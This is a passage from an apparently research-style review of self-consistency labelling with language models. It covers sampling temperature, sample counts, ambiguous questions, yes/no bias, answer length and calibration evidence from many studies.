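| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The averages leave out one outlying model. Two of the remaining models have identical results at every temperature, probably because of a copying error, but dropping one of them changes the averages by only one to three points.

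A higher temperature made the same threshold stricter. Llama 3 8B Instruct was right on 73 per cent of the questions that passed at a temperature of 0.3 and on 86 per cent of the smaller set that passed at 1.0. On harder medical questions, however, most models' agreed answers became no more accurate as the temperature rose.

Newer models can be so consistent that temperature hardly matters. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) tested three versions of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on marking responses against yes-or-no criteria. Repeated calls agreed so often that voting added little, and the agreement reflected stable marking tendencies, whether or not the marks were correct. The GPT models accepted a temperature setting only with reasoning switched off, so anyone labeling data with their reasoning modes can't choose the temperature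 and can only keep the other settings constant and report them.

Stable test scores do not guarantee stable answers, because individual answers can change in both directions without moving the average. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four recent open models on 1,094 questions at temperatures of 0 and 1 and found that average recall differed by less than 0.8 percentage points, but that average could hide changes in individual answers. Pinhanez and colleagues found that small models' overall accuracy was nearly identical across repetitions even when many of their answers changed.

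No temperature is best for every purpose. Sampling at a very low temperature rarely produces the model's alternative answers, while a high temperature adds mistakes that the model would otherwise rarely make. Kuhn and colleagues got their highest AUROC on TriviaQA at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and found that their method was not particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. Their later study used chat models and the cut-offs described above, which may explain part of the difference.

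### What the number of samples changes

An agreement rate is an estimate, and with five samples it is a rough one. Suppose a model gives its leading answer with probability 0.8. All five samples will match that answer 33 per cent of the time, and three or fewer will match it 26 per cent of the time. A dataset builder could easily record the same question as unanimous in one run and disputed in the next. With 50 samples, the measured rate will fall between 0.70 and 0.90 about 95 per cent of the time.

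Small samples also exaggerate agreement, because the most common answer is whichever one happens to come out ahead. If a model is evenly divided between two answers, the average agreement rate is 0.69 with five samples and 0.56 with 50. Unanimity becomes harder to reach with every extra sample. An answer with a probability of 0.95 is given in all five of five samples 77 per cent of the time, but in all 50 of 50 only 8 per cent of the time. Dataset builders therefore need to state the number of samples along with the temperature.

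A few samples can be enough to rank many questions, since errors on individual questions partly cancel out. On clear questions, the AUROC of Cole and colleagues' repetition score rose from 0.789 with three samples to 0.811 with five and 0.830 with ten. Computation grew in proportion to the number of samples, so going from five to ten doubled it for a gain of only 0.019.

Entropy estimated from small samples is too low on average, because rare meanings often fail to appear. A meaning with a probability of 0.05 will be absent from a set of ten samples about 60 per cent of the time. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared entropy estimates from smaller samples with a reference value from 100 samples and found that the usual count-based formula underestimated entropy.

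Their correction borrows from ecology, where researchers use the number of species seen only once to estimate how many a survey missed. In the 7, 2, 1 split, one of the ten answers has a meaning that appeared only once, so the next answer has roughly a one in ten chance of having a new meaning. The simplest version of the correction therefore estimates 3.3 meanings in total, compared with the three observed. McCabe and colleagues combined this estimate with another based on entailment scores. The result was closer to the 100-sample entropy than the usual formula's was in all 20 combinations of models and question sets. *SENECA* (2026) proposes another small-sample correction that was more accurate than existing ones in simulations.

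### Questions with several right answers

Cole and colleagues separate uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about its answer. Their example "Where does the new fallout game take place?" has a different answer for each game in the series. If a model interprets such a question in three ways, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and knows the answer to each, its agreement rate will be about 0.5. Five samples will all match about 3 per cent of the time, although every answer is right under one interpretation.

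Cole and colleagues had PaLM write out its interpretation of an ambiguous question before answering, then counted how many sampled answers matched, ignoring the interpretations. They accepted an answer if it was right under any reading. Repetition still separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.821 compared with 0.830 on clear questions. The AUROC for the model's own probability of its answer fell further, from 0.843 to 0.731. But with a threshold strict enough to keep accuracy at 80 per cent, PaLM could answer only 26 per cent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 45 per cent of the clear ones. Part of this drop came from its lower accuracy on the ambiguous set. The scores also could not identify which questions were ambiguous. The best method was right 58 per cent of the time on a set where 53 per cent of the questions were ambiguous.

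A clear question can also have several right answers. Goloburda and colleagues rewrote each of 539 questions in three versions. The first had one right answer, and the second accepted any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." A model that answers "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half is never wrong, but its agreement rate is about 0.5. If the split is uneven, a rule that labels minority answers false will mislabel a true one. The score for semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429 on the second version.

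The third version left out a detail needed to answer the question, so the only correct response was to ask for clarification. Here Goloburda and colleagues found the opposite failure, in which a model could repeatedly give answers based on the same interpretation.

Clarifying the question and sampling again is one way to find the cause of a disagreement. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) used a second model to diagnose the cause from the conflicting answers. Clarification greatly reduced the disagreement when the diagnosis was ambiguity, but had little effect when it was missing knowledge. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that disagreement predicts error better when it is known whether the question is ambiguous, but its method needs training questions already marked as ambiguous or clear,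 which a newly generated dataset doesn't have.

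## Why discard very short answers?

Sampled answers can agree for reasons that have little to do with what the model knows. A model that answers "Yes" five times may know the answer, or it may have had only two words to choose from. Some dataset builders therefore discard very short answers before assigning labels. Their reasons mostly concern what short answers tend to say rather than their length, and a filter based only on length may remove a disproportionate number of correct answers.

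### Small answer spaces

Suppose a model picks each answer at random from a set of equally likely options. For all the samples to agree, the first can be any option, but each later one has to match it.

| Number of options | Chance that five random samples all match |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0.39% |
| 1,000 | One in a trillion |

Random guessing alone does little to reduce label precision. If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 yes/no questions and guesses evenly on the other 40, its sampled answers will be unanimous on an average of 2.5 of the guessed questions, and half of those unanimous answers will be right. Label precision would be 98 per cent.

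Label precision falls much further if the model favours one answer when it guesses. Suppose it outputs "No" with a probability of 0.9 whenever it guesses. Its five samples then agree on 59 per cent of the guessed questions. If the correct answer to half of the guessed questions is "Yes", about 12 of the 84 agreed answers are wrong, and label precision falls to 86 per cent.

Such leanings are common. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) gave 12 open models about 6,600 yes/no questions. The correct answer to half of them was "Yes", but all the models leaned towards "No". On one set of simple reading-comprehension questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer 91 per cent of the time and scored 59 per cent. Correcting for the leaning raised its score to about 88 per cent, so the model's probabilities contained information that its answers did not show. The instruction-tuned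 version was much more balanced.

Some models seem to prefer the word "no" regardless of its meaning. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models favoured it even where it expressed agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that other models favour "yes".

The problem persists in newer models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on moral dilemmas at a temperature of 1. Every configuration showed some bias from the form of the question or the answer options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no", on a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so the experiment cannot show how many factual labels such a bias would make wrong.

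### Answers that state nothing

A model can repeat "I don't know" or "It depends" without stating anything a person could check. In *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025), Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 924 of 4,150 questions from SQuAD, a dataset based on Wikipedia passages, when asked them without the passages. A dataset builder who counts matching answers without checking for refusals could label many of these "true".

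Failed outputs can match too. Two empty outputs are identical, and two answers cut off by a token limit may share the same opening words without stating the requested fact.

An early question-answering system shows why length is a poor test for empty answers. In *Unsupervised Natural Question Answering with a Small Model*, Andrews and Witteveen (2019) gave the smallest version of GPT-2 relevant sentences from Wikipedia and sampled 100 answers to each question. They rejected stock replies such as "yes/no", "I don't know" and "none", along with answers that repeated the question. When asked who is the richest club in the championship, the model gave the rejected answer "The richest club in the championship". The system accepted "4 inches" as the size of an iPhone screen. A filter that discarded short answers would have favoured the first answer over the second.

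Stock replies can also be correct. For example, "None" is the right answer to "How many moons does Venus have?" Refusals are often longer than factual answers, so a minimum length could remove "Paris" and keep "I don't have enough information to answer this question."

Very short answers also cause false matches when software checks whether a response contains the reference answer. *FacLens* (2024), which presents a probe that predicts factual errors before a model answers, drops questions whose reference answers have three characters or fewer. The answer "10", for example, would match any response containing "1910".

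There is little evidence for a further concern, that a one-word answer gives a probe too few tokens to read. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work in which signals of truth were concentrated in the tokens that state the exact answer, and a one-word answer is made up almost entirely of those tokens. The position at which the probe reads may matter more than the length of the answer. Von Klinski and colleagues got markedly better results from a truth probe when they read the activations at the marker that ends the model's turn instead of at the last token of the statement. But they were testing for lies told in a role and did not study very short answers.

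### Wrong answers tend to be longer

Discarding short answers improves label precision only if they are wrong more often than long ones, and in factual question answering the opposite seems to be true. Janiak and colleagues showed two models five examples of brief answers, such as "Paris" and "100", and asked them to answer as briefly as possible. GPT-4o-mini graded their responses against reference answers. Wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones, enough that length alone was a fairly good error detector. The table gives its AUROC, averaged over three question sets.

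| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of the sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Using only the average length of the answers, and not their content, gave 81 per cent of semantic entropy's advantage over guessing for Llama and 92 per cent for Mistral.

Refusals may explain part of this, because Janiak and colleagues counted them as wrong. By their figures, refusals made up about 27 per cent of Llama's wrong answers on two of the three question sets. But Mistral refused only 11 of 3,842 trivia questions, and the AUROC for the length of a single Mistral answer was highest on that set, at 0.729.

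Janiak and colleagues suggest that models elaborate to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one error leads to others. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found little evidence that errors spread this way in biographies written by GPT-4o. When they put a false statement in the first sentence, the share of correct facts in the second sentence fell by only half a percentage point. Accuracy still fell with length, from 94.5 per cent of facts correct at 100 words to 90.5 per cent at 500, mainly because the model ran out of facts it could reproduce reliably.

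Discarding very short answers could lower label precision if it removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that 700 of 1,000 agreed answers are right, and a minimum length removes 30 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. That leaves 490 right and 270 wrong, so precision falls from 70 to 64 per cent. No one appears to have published a self-consistency dataset with and without a minimum answer length, so the filter's real effect has not been measured.

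*When is the consistent prediction likely to be a correct prediction?* (Nguyen, Mekala and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment, which filtered outputs by the length of their reasoning rather than of their final answer. It compared majority votes over all outputs with votes over only those longer than 60 tokens. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, the minimum length raised Mixtral 8x7B's accuracy from 38.0 to 49.7 per cent and Llama 2 70B's from 32.9 to 42.8 per cent. On classifying reviews as positive or negative, Mixtral's accuracy barely changed and Llama's fell by almost five percentage points.

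The experiment also showed that agreement is an imperfect sign of accuracy. On the arithmetic problems, short outputs agreed with one another about as often as long ones, but their majority answers were less accurate, probably because they less often included written-out working. This is no reason to discard short final answers, since both short and long outputs could end in the same answer, such as "18".

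The result also does not carry over to models trained to reason at length. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) compared several attempts at the same question and found the shortest line of reasoning up to 34.5 percentage points more accurate than the longest. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), wrong responses were longer for nearly every model tested. The pattern held for responses well below the token limit, so cut-off responses were not the only cause.

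### When length distorts the score

How strongly answer length predicts errors depends on the marking method. Many researchers have used ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap in wording between an answer and a reference. It penalises "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" when the reference is "1813". When Janiak and colleagues gave Mistral no example answers, the length of its answers predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.908 under ROUGE-L marking and 0.644 under GPT-4o-mini marking.

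Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain how such distortions arise. Let A be a score's true AUROC, a the share of answers marked right that are right, and b the share of answers marked wrong that are wrong. If the marking errors are unrelated to the score, their formula simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

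If a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74 and one of 0.70 appears as 0.66. Marking errors of this kind shrink every AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so the better score still has the higher AUROC.

This protection disappears if length affects both the score and the marking. Suppose there are 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and half of each group are long. Length is then unrelated to correctness, and its AUROC is 0.5. If the marker mistakenly marks all 50 long right answers as wrong, the 50 answers it marks right are all short, and 100 of the 150 it marks wrong are long. The measured AUROC of length rises to 0.83, although length still can't help find answers that are actually wrong.

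Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of marking answers, on four models and four question sets. Uncertainty scores based only on answer length were competitive when the marking relied on shared words or on numerical representations of the text. They came last when the marking was done by language models, whose marks agreed best with human ratings of 450 answers.

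Janiak and colleagues found length more useful than Santilli and colleagues did, even when a language model marked the answers. The prompts may explain the difference. Janiak and colleagues asked for the briefest possible answer, while Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which leaves less room for right and wrong answers to differ in length.

Language models also make mistakes when marking answers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compared seven models with a human annotator on 900 answers, and none agreed with the annotator as closely as a second person did. With some prompts, the models rejected true details only because the short reference did not mention them. Longer answers can include more such details, so the marking may account for part of the apparent link between length and error.

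Uncertainty scores detect more than differences in length. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 scores and found no recurring dependence on length. They checked this only on RAGTruth, a set of summaries and other responses averaging 194 tokens, so the finding may not apply to one-word answers. Longer responses still contained errors more often. For Llama 2 13B, the share with at least one unsupported passage rose from 27 per cent in the shortest fifth of responses to 85 per cent in the longest. Longer responses have more sentences that could contain an error. If the risk were a constant 10 per cent per sentence, 27 per cent of 3-sentence responses and 85 per cent of 18-sentence responses would contain at least one.

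In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) measured three models' confidence in the first token of short factual answers. This confidence is correlated with agreement in meaning among sampled answers, and it was lower for longer answers. When the study controlled for whether the answer was right, the correlation between length and confidence almost vanished on the PopQA question set, but a weak correlation of about −0.18 remained on TriviaQA for two of the models.

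### Alternatives to a length filter

Builders can filter by the type of answer instead. A language model can mark each answer as a refusal, a fragment or a factual claim, so the builder can keep "1890" and drop "It depends". Yes/no questions are best rewritten as open ones. In Huang's study, models also stated their moral decisions in free text, which a separate model classified. Two families of judge models agreed on 99.3 per cent of the decisions that both classified, so free-text answers need not be hard to compare.

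If the dataset has to keep yes/no questions, drawing more samples helps only partly. Nine random yes/no answers are as unlikely to all match as five random answers to a four-option question, but a model that says "No" 90 per cent of the time will still give nine matching answers 39 per cent of the time. Asking the question in both directions is a better test. A model that says "No" both when asked whether the Forth Bridge opened before Tower Bridge and when asked whether it opened after is probably biased towards answering "No".

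Builders with access to token probabilities can also correct the leaning directly. Bhatt and Ivanova's correction needed about 100 questions with known answers and rarely worked when transferred to a different model, prompt or dataset. An older method, which estimates the leaning from unlabelled questions, did almost as well on the reading-comprehension set, adding 26.5 points to Llama's accuracy compared with 28.9 for Bhatt and Ivanova's. The older method is better suited to generated questions, which have no answer key, but it could overcorrect if most of the true answers are "No".

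*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* applied Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance across a whole dataset, to repeated calls of the same model. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected from the overall frequency of each answer, then divides by the largest possible improvement over chance. If a model answers "No" to 90 per cent of questions, two unrelated answers will match 82 per cent of the time, so observed agreement of 85 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.17. A low kappa can show a builder that a set of yes/no labels is weak, but it cannot identify the bad ones.

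When training a probe, builders can pair each answer labelled true with one of similar length labelled false. Otherwise the probe may learn to recognise short answers. *Rift* (2026), a study of deception, made a similar check by adding neutral filler to its shorter prompts until the lengths matched. The signal it studied weakened slightly but still separated every honest prompt from its dishonest counterpart.

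Controlling for length can also reverse a result. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested 50 questions and found that concise answers were more faithful to their sources than detailed ones. After a statistical adjustment for length, the detailed answers scored higher, at 0.824 to 0.714. A probe's AUROC could shift in the same way, so builders who match lengths should report the result before and after matching.

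## Why would an answer that a model repeats be true?

Filtering out yes/no replies and refusals removes many of the answers that match for trivial reasons. For the rest, dataset builders still need a reason to think that a repeated answer is a true one. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, give the usual reason. If a model has learned a fact well, it should concentrate its probability on the right answer. If it has not, it should spread its probability over answers that merely seem plausible. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

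1. If a model knows the answer to a question, nearly all its samples give that answer.
2. If it does not know the answer, its samples give different answers.
3. So when the samples agree, the model knows the answer, and the answer is true.

Saying that a model "knows" an answer here means only that training has led it to assign the right answer a high probability. A model can also assign a high probability to a wrong answer, so we can conclude that a repeated answer is probably true only if that rarely happens.

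The value of repetition as evidence depends heavily on this extra premise. A model that gives the right answer with a probability of 0.95 will give it five times out of five on 77 per cent of such questions. A model that guesses evenly among ten answers will give the same one five times on about one question in 10,000. Five matches therefore favour knowledge over guessing by nearly 8,000 to 1. But a model that gives a wrong answer with a probability of 0.95 also repeats it five times on 77 per cent of questions, so five matches are no evidence for knowledge over a firmly held misconception.

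### Five samples or twenty

Suppose a dataset builder asks a model 1,000 questions, sampling several answers to each. On 600 questions, the model gives the right answer with a probability of 0.95. On 250, it picks evenly among ten answers, one of which is right. On the remaining 150, it repeats a misconception, giving one particular wrong answer with a probability of 0.95. The builder labels an answer true only if all the sampled answers to that question match.

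| Samples per question | Known questions kept | Guesses kept | Misconceptions kept | Coverage | Label precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 250 | 150 | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | 514 | 3 | 129 | 65% | 80% |
| 5 | 464 | 0 | 116 | 58% | 80% |
| 20 | 215 | 0 | 54 | 27% | 80% |

Three samples are enough to remove nearly all the guesses. After that, each extra sample removes known answers and misconceptions at the same rate, so precision can't rise above 600 out of 750. Going from five samples to twenty quadruples the sampling and loses more than half the correct labels, with no gain in precision.

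Precision depends on how consistently the model gives its wrong answers. If it gives them with probability 0.80 instead of 0.95, precision is 90 per cent with five samples and 99 per cent with twenty. If the probability is 0.98, precision is 77 per cent with five samples and 68 per cent with twenty. Once the guesses are gone, a stricter rule helps only if the model repeats its false answers less reliably than its true ones.

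Checking for agreement can also reject a right answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong ones. Under the PINOSE rule, which compares each of nine answers with the other eight, the right answer is labelled "false" about 72 per cent of the time and "true" about 10 per cent. More samples make the mistake more likely, because the right answer's share gets closer to 40 per cent, and it needs a majority. A builder could accept the most common answer instead, which would keep the right answer here. But that rule would also accept an answer to each of the 250 guessed questions above, and about 90 per cent of those answers would be wrong.

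### Samples as jurors

The hope that more votes will bring more truth has a respectable source. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the first jury theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets it out, a group takes a majority vote between two alternatives, under two assumptions about the voters. One is competence: each voter is more likely than not to be right. The other is independence: one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. If each of n voters (an odd number) is right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

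P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. With p at 0.6, nine voters reach the right verdict 73 per cent of the time and 101 voters about 98 per cent. With p at 0.4, the same formula gives 27 and 2 per cent, so a larger group of incompetent voters is more reliably wrong.

Five samples from a model cannot satisfy both of the jury theorem's assumptions, independence and competence, at once. For a single question, the samples are independent because each is a separate draw from the model's fixed answer distribution for that question. But the competence assumption fails, because each sample is right 95 per cent of the time on a question the model knows and at most 5 per cent of the time on a question where it has a misconception. In the second case, drawing more samples makes the majority answer more likely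 to be wrong.

For a question drawn at random from the 1,000, each sample is right 59.5 per cent of the time, so the competence assumption holds, but independence fails. A sample is wrong 41 per cent of the time overall, but if one sample is wrong, a second sample for the same question is wrong 87 per cent of the time, because it comes from the same model with the same gaps in knowledge. A jury of 101 independent voters with this level of competence would be right about 97 per cent of the time, while the most common of 101 answers from this model would be right on only 62.5 per cent of questions.

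Dietrich (2008) argues that this is a general problem with Condorcet's theorem, because whether either assumption is justified depends on the meaning of probability, and no meaning justifies both. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, also see a fundamental tension between the two assumptions, and they criticise the conclusion that a huge group would be infallible. Human jurors have this problem because they hear the same evidence, but it is extreme for samples from one model, which share everything except the random draws.

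People who label data separately come closer to Condorcet's conditions. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, study tasks with two possible labels and annotators who all make errors at the same rate, below one half. They prove that a majority vote is then as accurate as any method could be if each label's true share of the data exceeds the error rate. With a 20 per cent error rate, for example, the rarer label must make up more than 20 per cent of the data. They also note that majority voting fails once wrong annotations dominate. Wrong answers also dominate when a model has learned a misconception.

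Xue and colleagues tested how well a model's sampled answers can be used to judge whether an answer is correct. They scored whether each sampled answer entailed each of the others, then used correct labels to train a neural network that approximates the best detector possible from those scores. For three models and two question sets, the best existing agreement measures came close to the network's performance. Adding answers from a second model improved the best performance possible, sometimes even when the second model was weaker. A second model makes some different mistakes, so its answers add information that more samples from the first cannot.

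### Calibration carries the argument

The missing premise is that a model rarely concentrates its probability on a wrong answer. This requires the model to be calibrated, so that, for example, 95 per cent of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.95 are right. In the worked example, only 80 per cent of the 750 such answers are right, because 150 are misconceptions. If the model were calibrated, at most 38 would be misconceptions, and label precision would be about 95 per cent.

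Calibration is always an average over some set of questions. A model can be well calibrated on general trivia but badly overconfident on nutrition, so someone using it to build a dataset of nutrition questions would get far less accurate labels than the average suggests.

Early evidence was encouraging for base models, which have only been through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options by letter, the largest model's probabilities for the options closely matched how often those options were right. This match, called calibration, generally improved with model size and when the prompt included worked examples. It got much worse when "none of the above"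 replaced one option.

When a model answers with a single letter sampled at a temperature of 1, the probability it assigns to that letter is the share of samples expected to match it. Kadavath and colleagues did not expect the result to hold without visible options, because a model could then split its probability between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Most generated questions don't list options.

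They also looked briefly at models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards responses people prefer. These models appeared badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three test sets. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) similarly shows that GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice options were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and noticeably worse afterwards. Kalai and colleagues reprint this comparison in their 2025 preprint.

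Raising the sampling temperature can bring average agreement closer to accuracy, but it does not separate true answers from false ones. On a question with two possible answers, a temperature of 2.5 turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.76. In the worked example, that would bring the agreement rate close to the 80 per cent of concentrated answers that are right. But it would lower agreement on known answers and misconceptions alike, so label precision would not improve, although the builder would have a more realistic estimate of it. Lowering the temperature raises agreement without making the repeated answers any more likely to be true.

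More recent models show the same deterioration after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They also separated the effect of tuning from that of the chat template, the formatting that marks which text is the user's and which is the model's. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The figures below are averages over the six models.

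| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68% | 6 points |
| Instruction-tuned, no chat template | 72% | 19 points |
| Instruction-tuned, with chat template | 73% | 22 points |

The increase in calibration error varied widely between models. With tuning and the template, the error rose from 6 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 70B and from 6 to 42 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models rated an answer as more likely to be right when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as a user's. Asking a model to confirm its own answer is therefore a poor substitute for an independent check.

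### Open questions and sampled answers

The most direct evidence on agreement rates comes from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025). They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by final answer or meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group was right. Their more than 650 tests covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of open-ended questions, two on mathematics and two on facts.

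Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and their size and accuracy made little difference. Even a small, inaccurate base model can therefore label answers reliably. Few of its answers will pass a high self-consistency threshold, but most of those that do should be right.

Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models descended from Mistral 7B to see which kind of post-training caused this. The base model and a version trained to imitate example responses were fairly well calibrated. A version trained further with direct preference optimization, the method that Tian and colleagues used with agreement scores, was significantly miscalibrated.

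Written-out reasoning also made models miscalibrated on mathematics, but often in the safer direction, toward underconfidence. Base models that reasoned through GSM8K's arithmetic problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but often led by only a modest margin, so a strict threshold would discard many correct labels. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on harder competition problems. SAND-Math contains problems of this harder kind, and DeepSeek-R1, which wrote and solved them, is a post-trained reasoning model.

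Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the calibration of base models to the pretraining objective. Suppose that on some questions a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.7, but that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct text. At 0.7, the part of the penalty that depends on this choice averages 0.696 nats. Lowering the probability to 0.6 and sharing the rest among the other answers reduces it to 0.673, the minimum. A well-trained model should already have made such an easy improvement.

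They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when it has no improvement of this type left to make. That real training finds all such improvements is a conjecture with partial proofs and good experimental support. To make one, a model must in effect estimate how likely it is to end up at each answer before it writes the first word. This is plausible for a question about a capital city but much less so for a long calculation, which would explain why reasoning breaks the pattern.

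The explanation also covers only questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, because the benchmark was built around common misconceptions, but they did not test this. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA, but they included the answer options in the prompt. A model given the right answer among the options may avoid a mistake it would make on an open question.

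Developers could also train models for calibrated agreement. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes training that credits each sampled answer for both its correctness and its consistency with the other samples. This changes the distribution that agreement measures, so a threshold that works for one version of a model may mean something different for the next.

### Rare facts and rewarded guesses

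*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026; preprint 2025) proves that a calibrated model will make some errors even if its training data contain none. The proof uses the model as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when generating statements is then at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus two terms that are usually small. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training data, no classifier can tell the true date from the false ones, so a calibrated model that names dates will often name wrong ones.

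For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn, they prove a more specific bound. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples and s is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by N. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20 per cent and N is 100 million, the error rate is at least 18 per cent, less δ. The share of facts seen only once matters because it estimates how many facts the model never saw. McCabe and colleagues borrowed the same idea from ecology to count unseen meanings.

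Agreement is best at catching errors that a model makes by guessing without information. A model that guessed a birthday evenly among 365 dates would give the same date all five times in about one of every 18 billion sets of five guesses. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which fits this pattern. A dataset labelled by agreement will therefore contain mostly facts that the training data repeated.

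The theorem does not provide the same assurance about other errors. A model that settled on one arbitrary date for each unfamiliar person would be unanimous and almost always wrong. It would also have a large δ, so the bound would be of little use for it. The proof also assumes error-free training data, so it does not cover falsehoods that recur in the data, which a model can learn as firmly as facts.

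A model can also repeat an error because it cannot represent the problem. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an older type of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", so if both are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. If it always continued with "her mind", its samples would agree perfectly on both sentences, even though the second should end with "his mind".

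Post-training can also make wrong answers agree. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. On the others, a guess can score higher than an admission of uncertainty but never lower. This scoring also favours repeating one guess. Suppose a model accurately assigns three possible dates probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If it samples its answer from these probabilities, it will be right 34 per cent of the time. If it always gives the first date, it will be right 40 per cent of the time. Training that rewards accuracy therefore pushes the agreement rate from 40 to 100 per cent, even though the answer is still more likely to be wrong than right. Kadavath and colleagues similarly wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward.

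Training could instead teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that made no errors would have to be poorly calibrated in their sense, because it would withhold guesses that a calibrated model makes. Its repeated answers would still be good labels once the dataset builder had removed the refusals. Poor calibration ruins labels only when it makes the model overconfident in wrong answers.

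Kalai and colleagues also tried an agreement rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. The rule reduced errors for all four models, but between 13 and 37 per cent of the answers that passed were still wrong (calculated from the published scores). It also rejected many right answers, so the share of questions answered correctly fell from 71 to 61 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49 to 36 per cent for Grok 4.

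## How often is the agreed answer right?

Published error rates for answers that a model repeats range from about 1 per cent for GPT-5 on law school admission tests to 79 per cent on a set of expert-level medical questions. The rate depends on how often the model is right overall and on whether its wrong answers vary from sample to sample.

### Frequency and accuracy on SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 factual questions on which Kalai and colleagues later tried their agreement rule. Each question has a single short answer that two people found independently. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The set includes only questions for which at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong, so it is harder than ordinary trivia.

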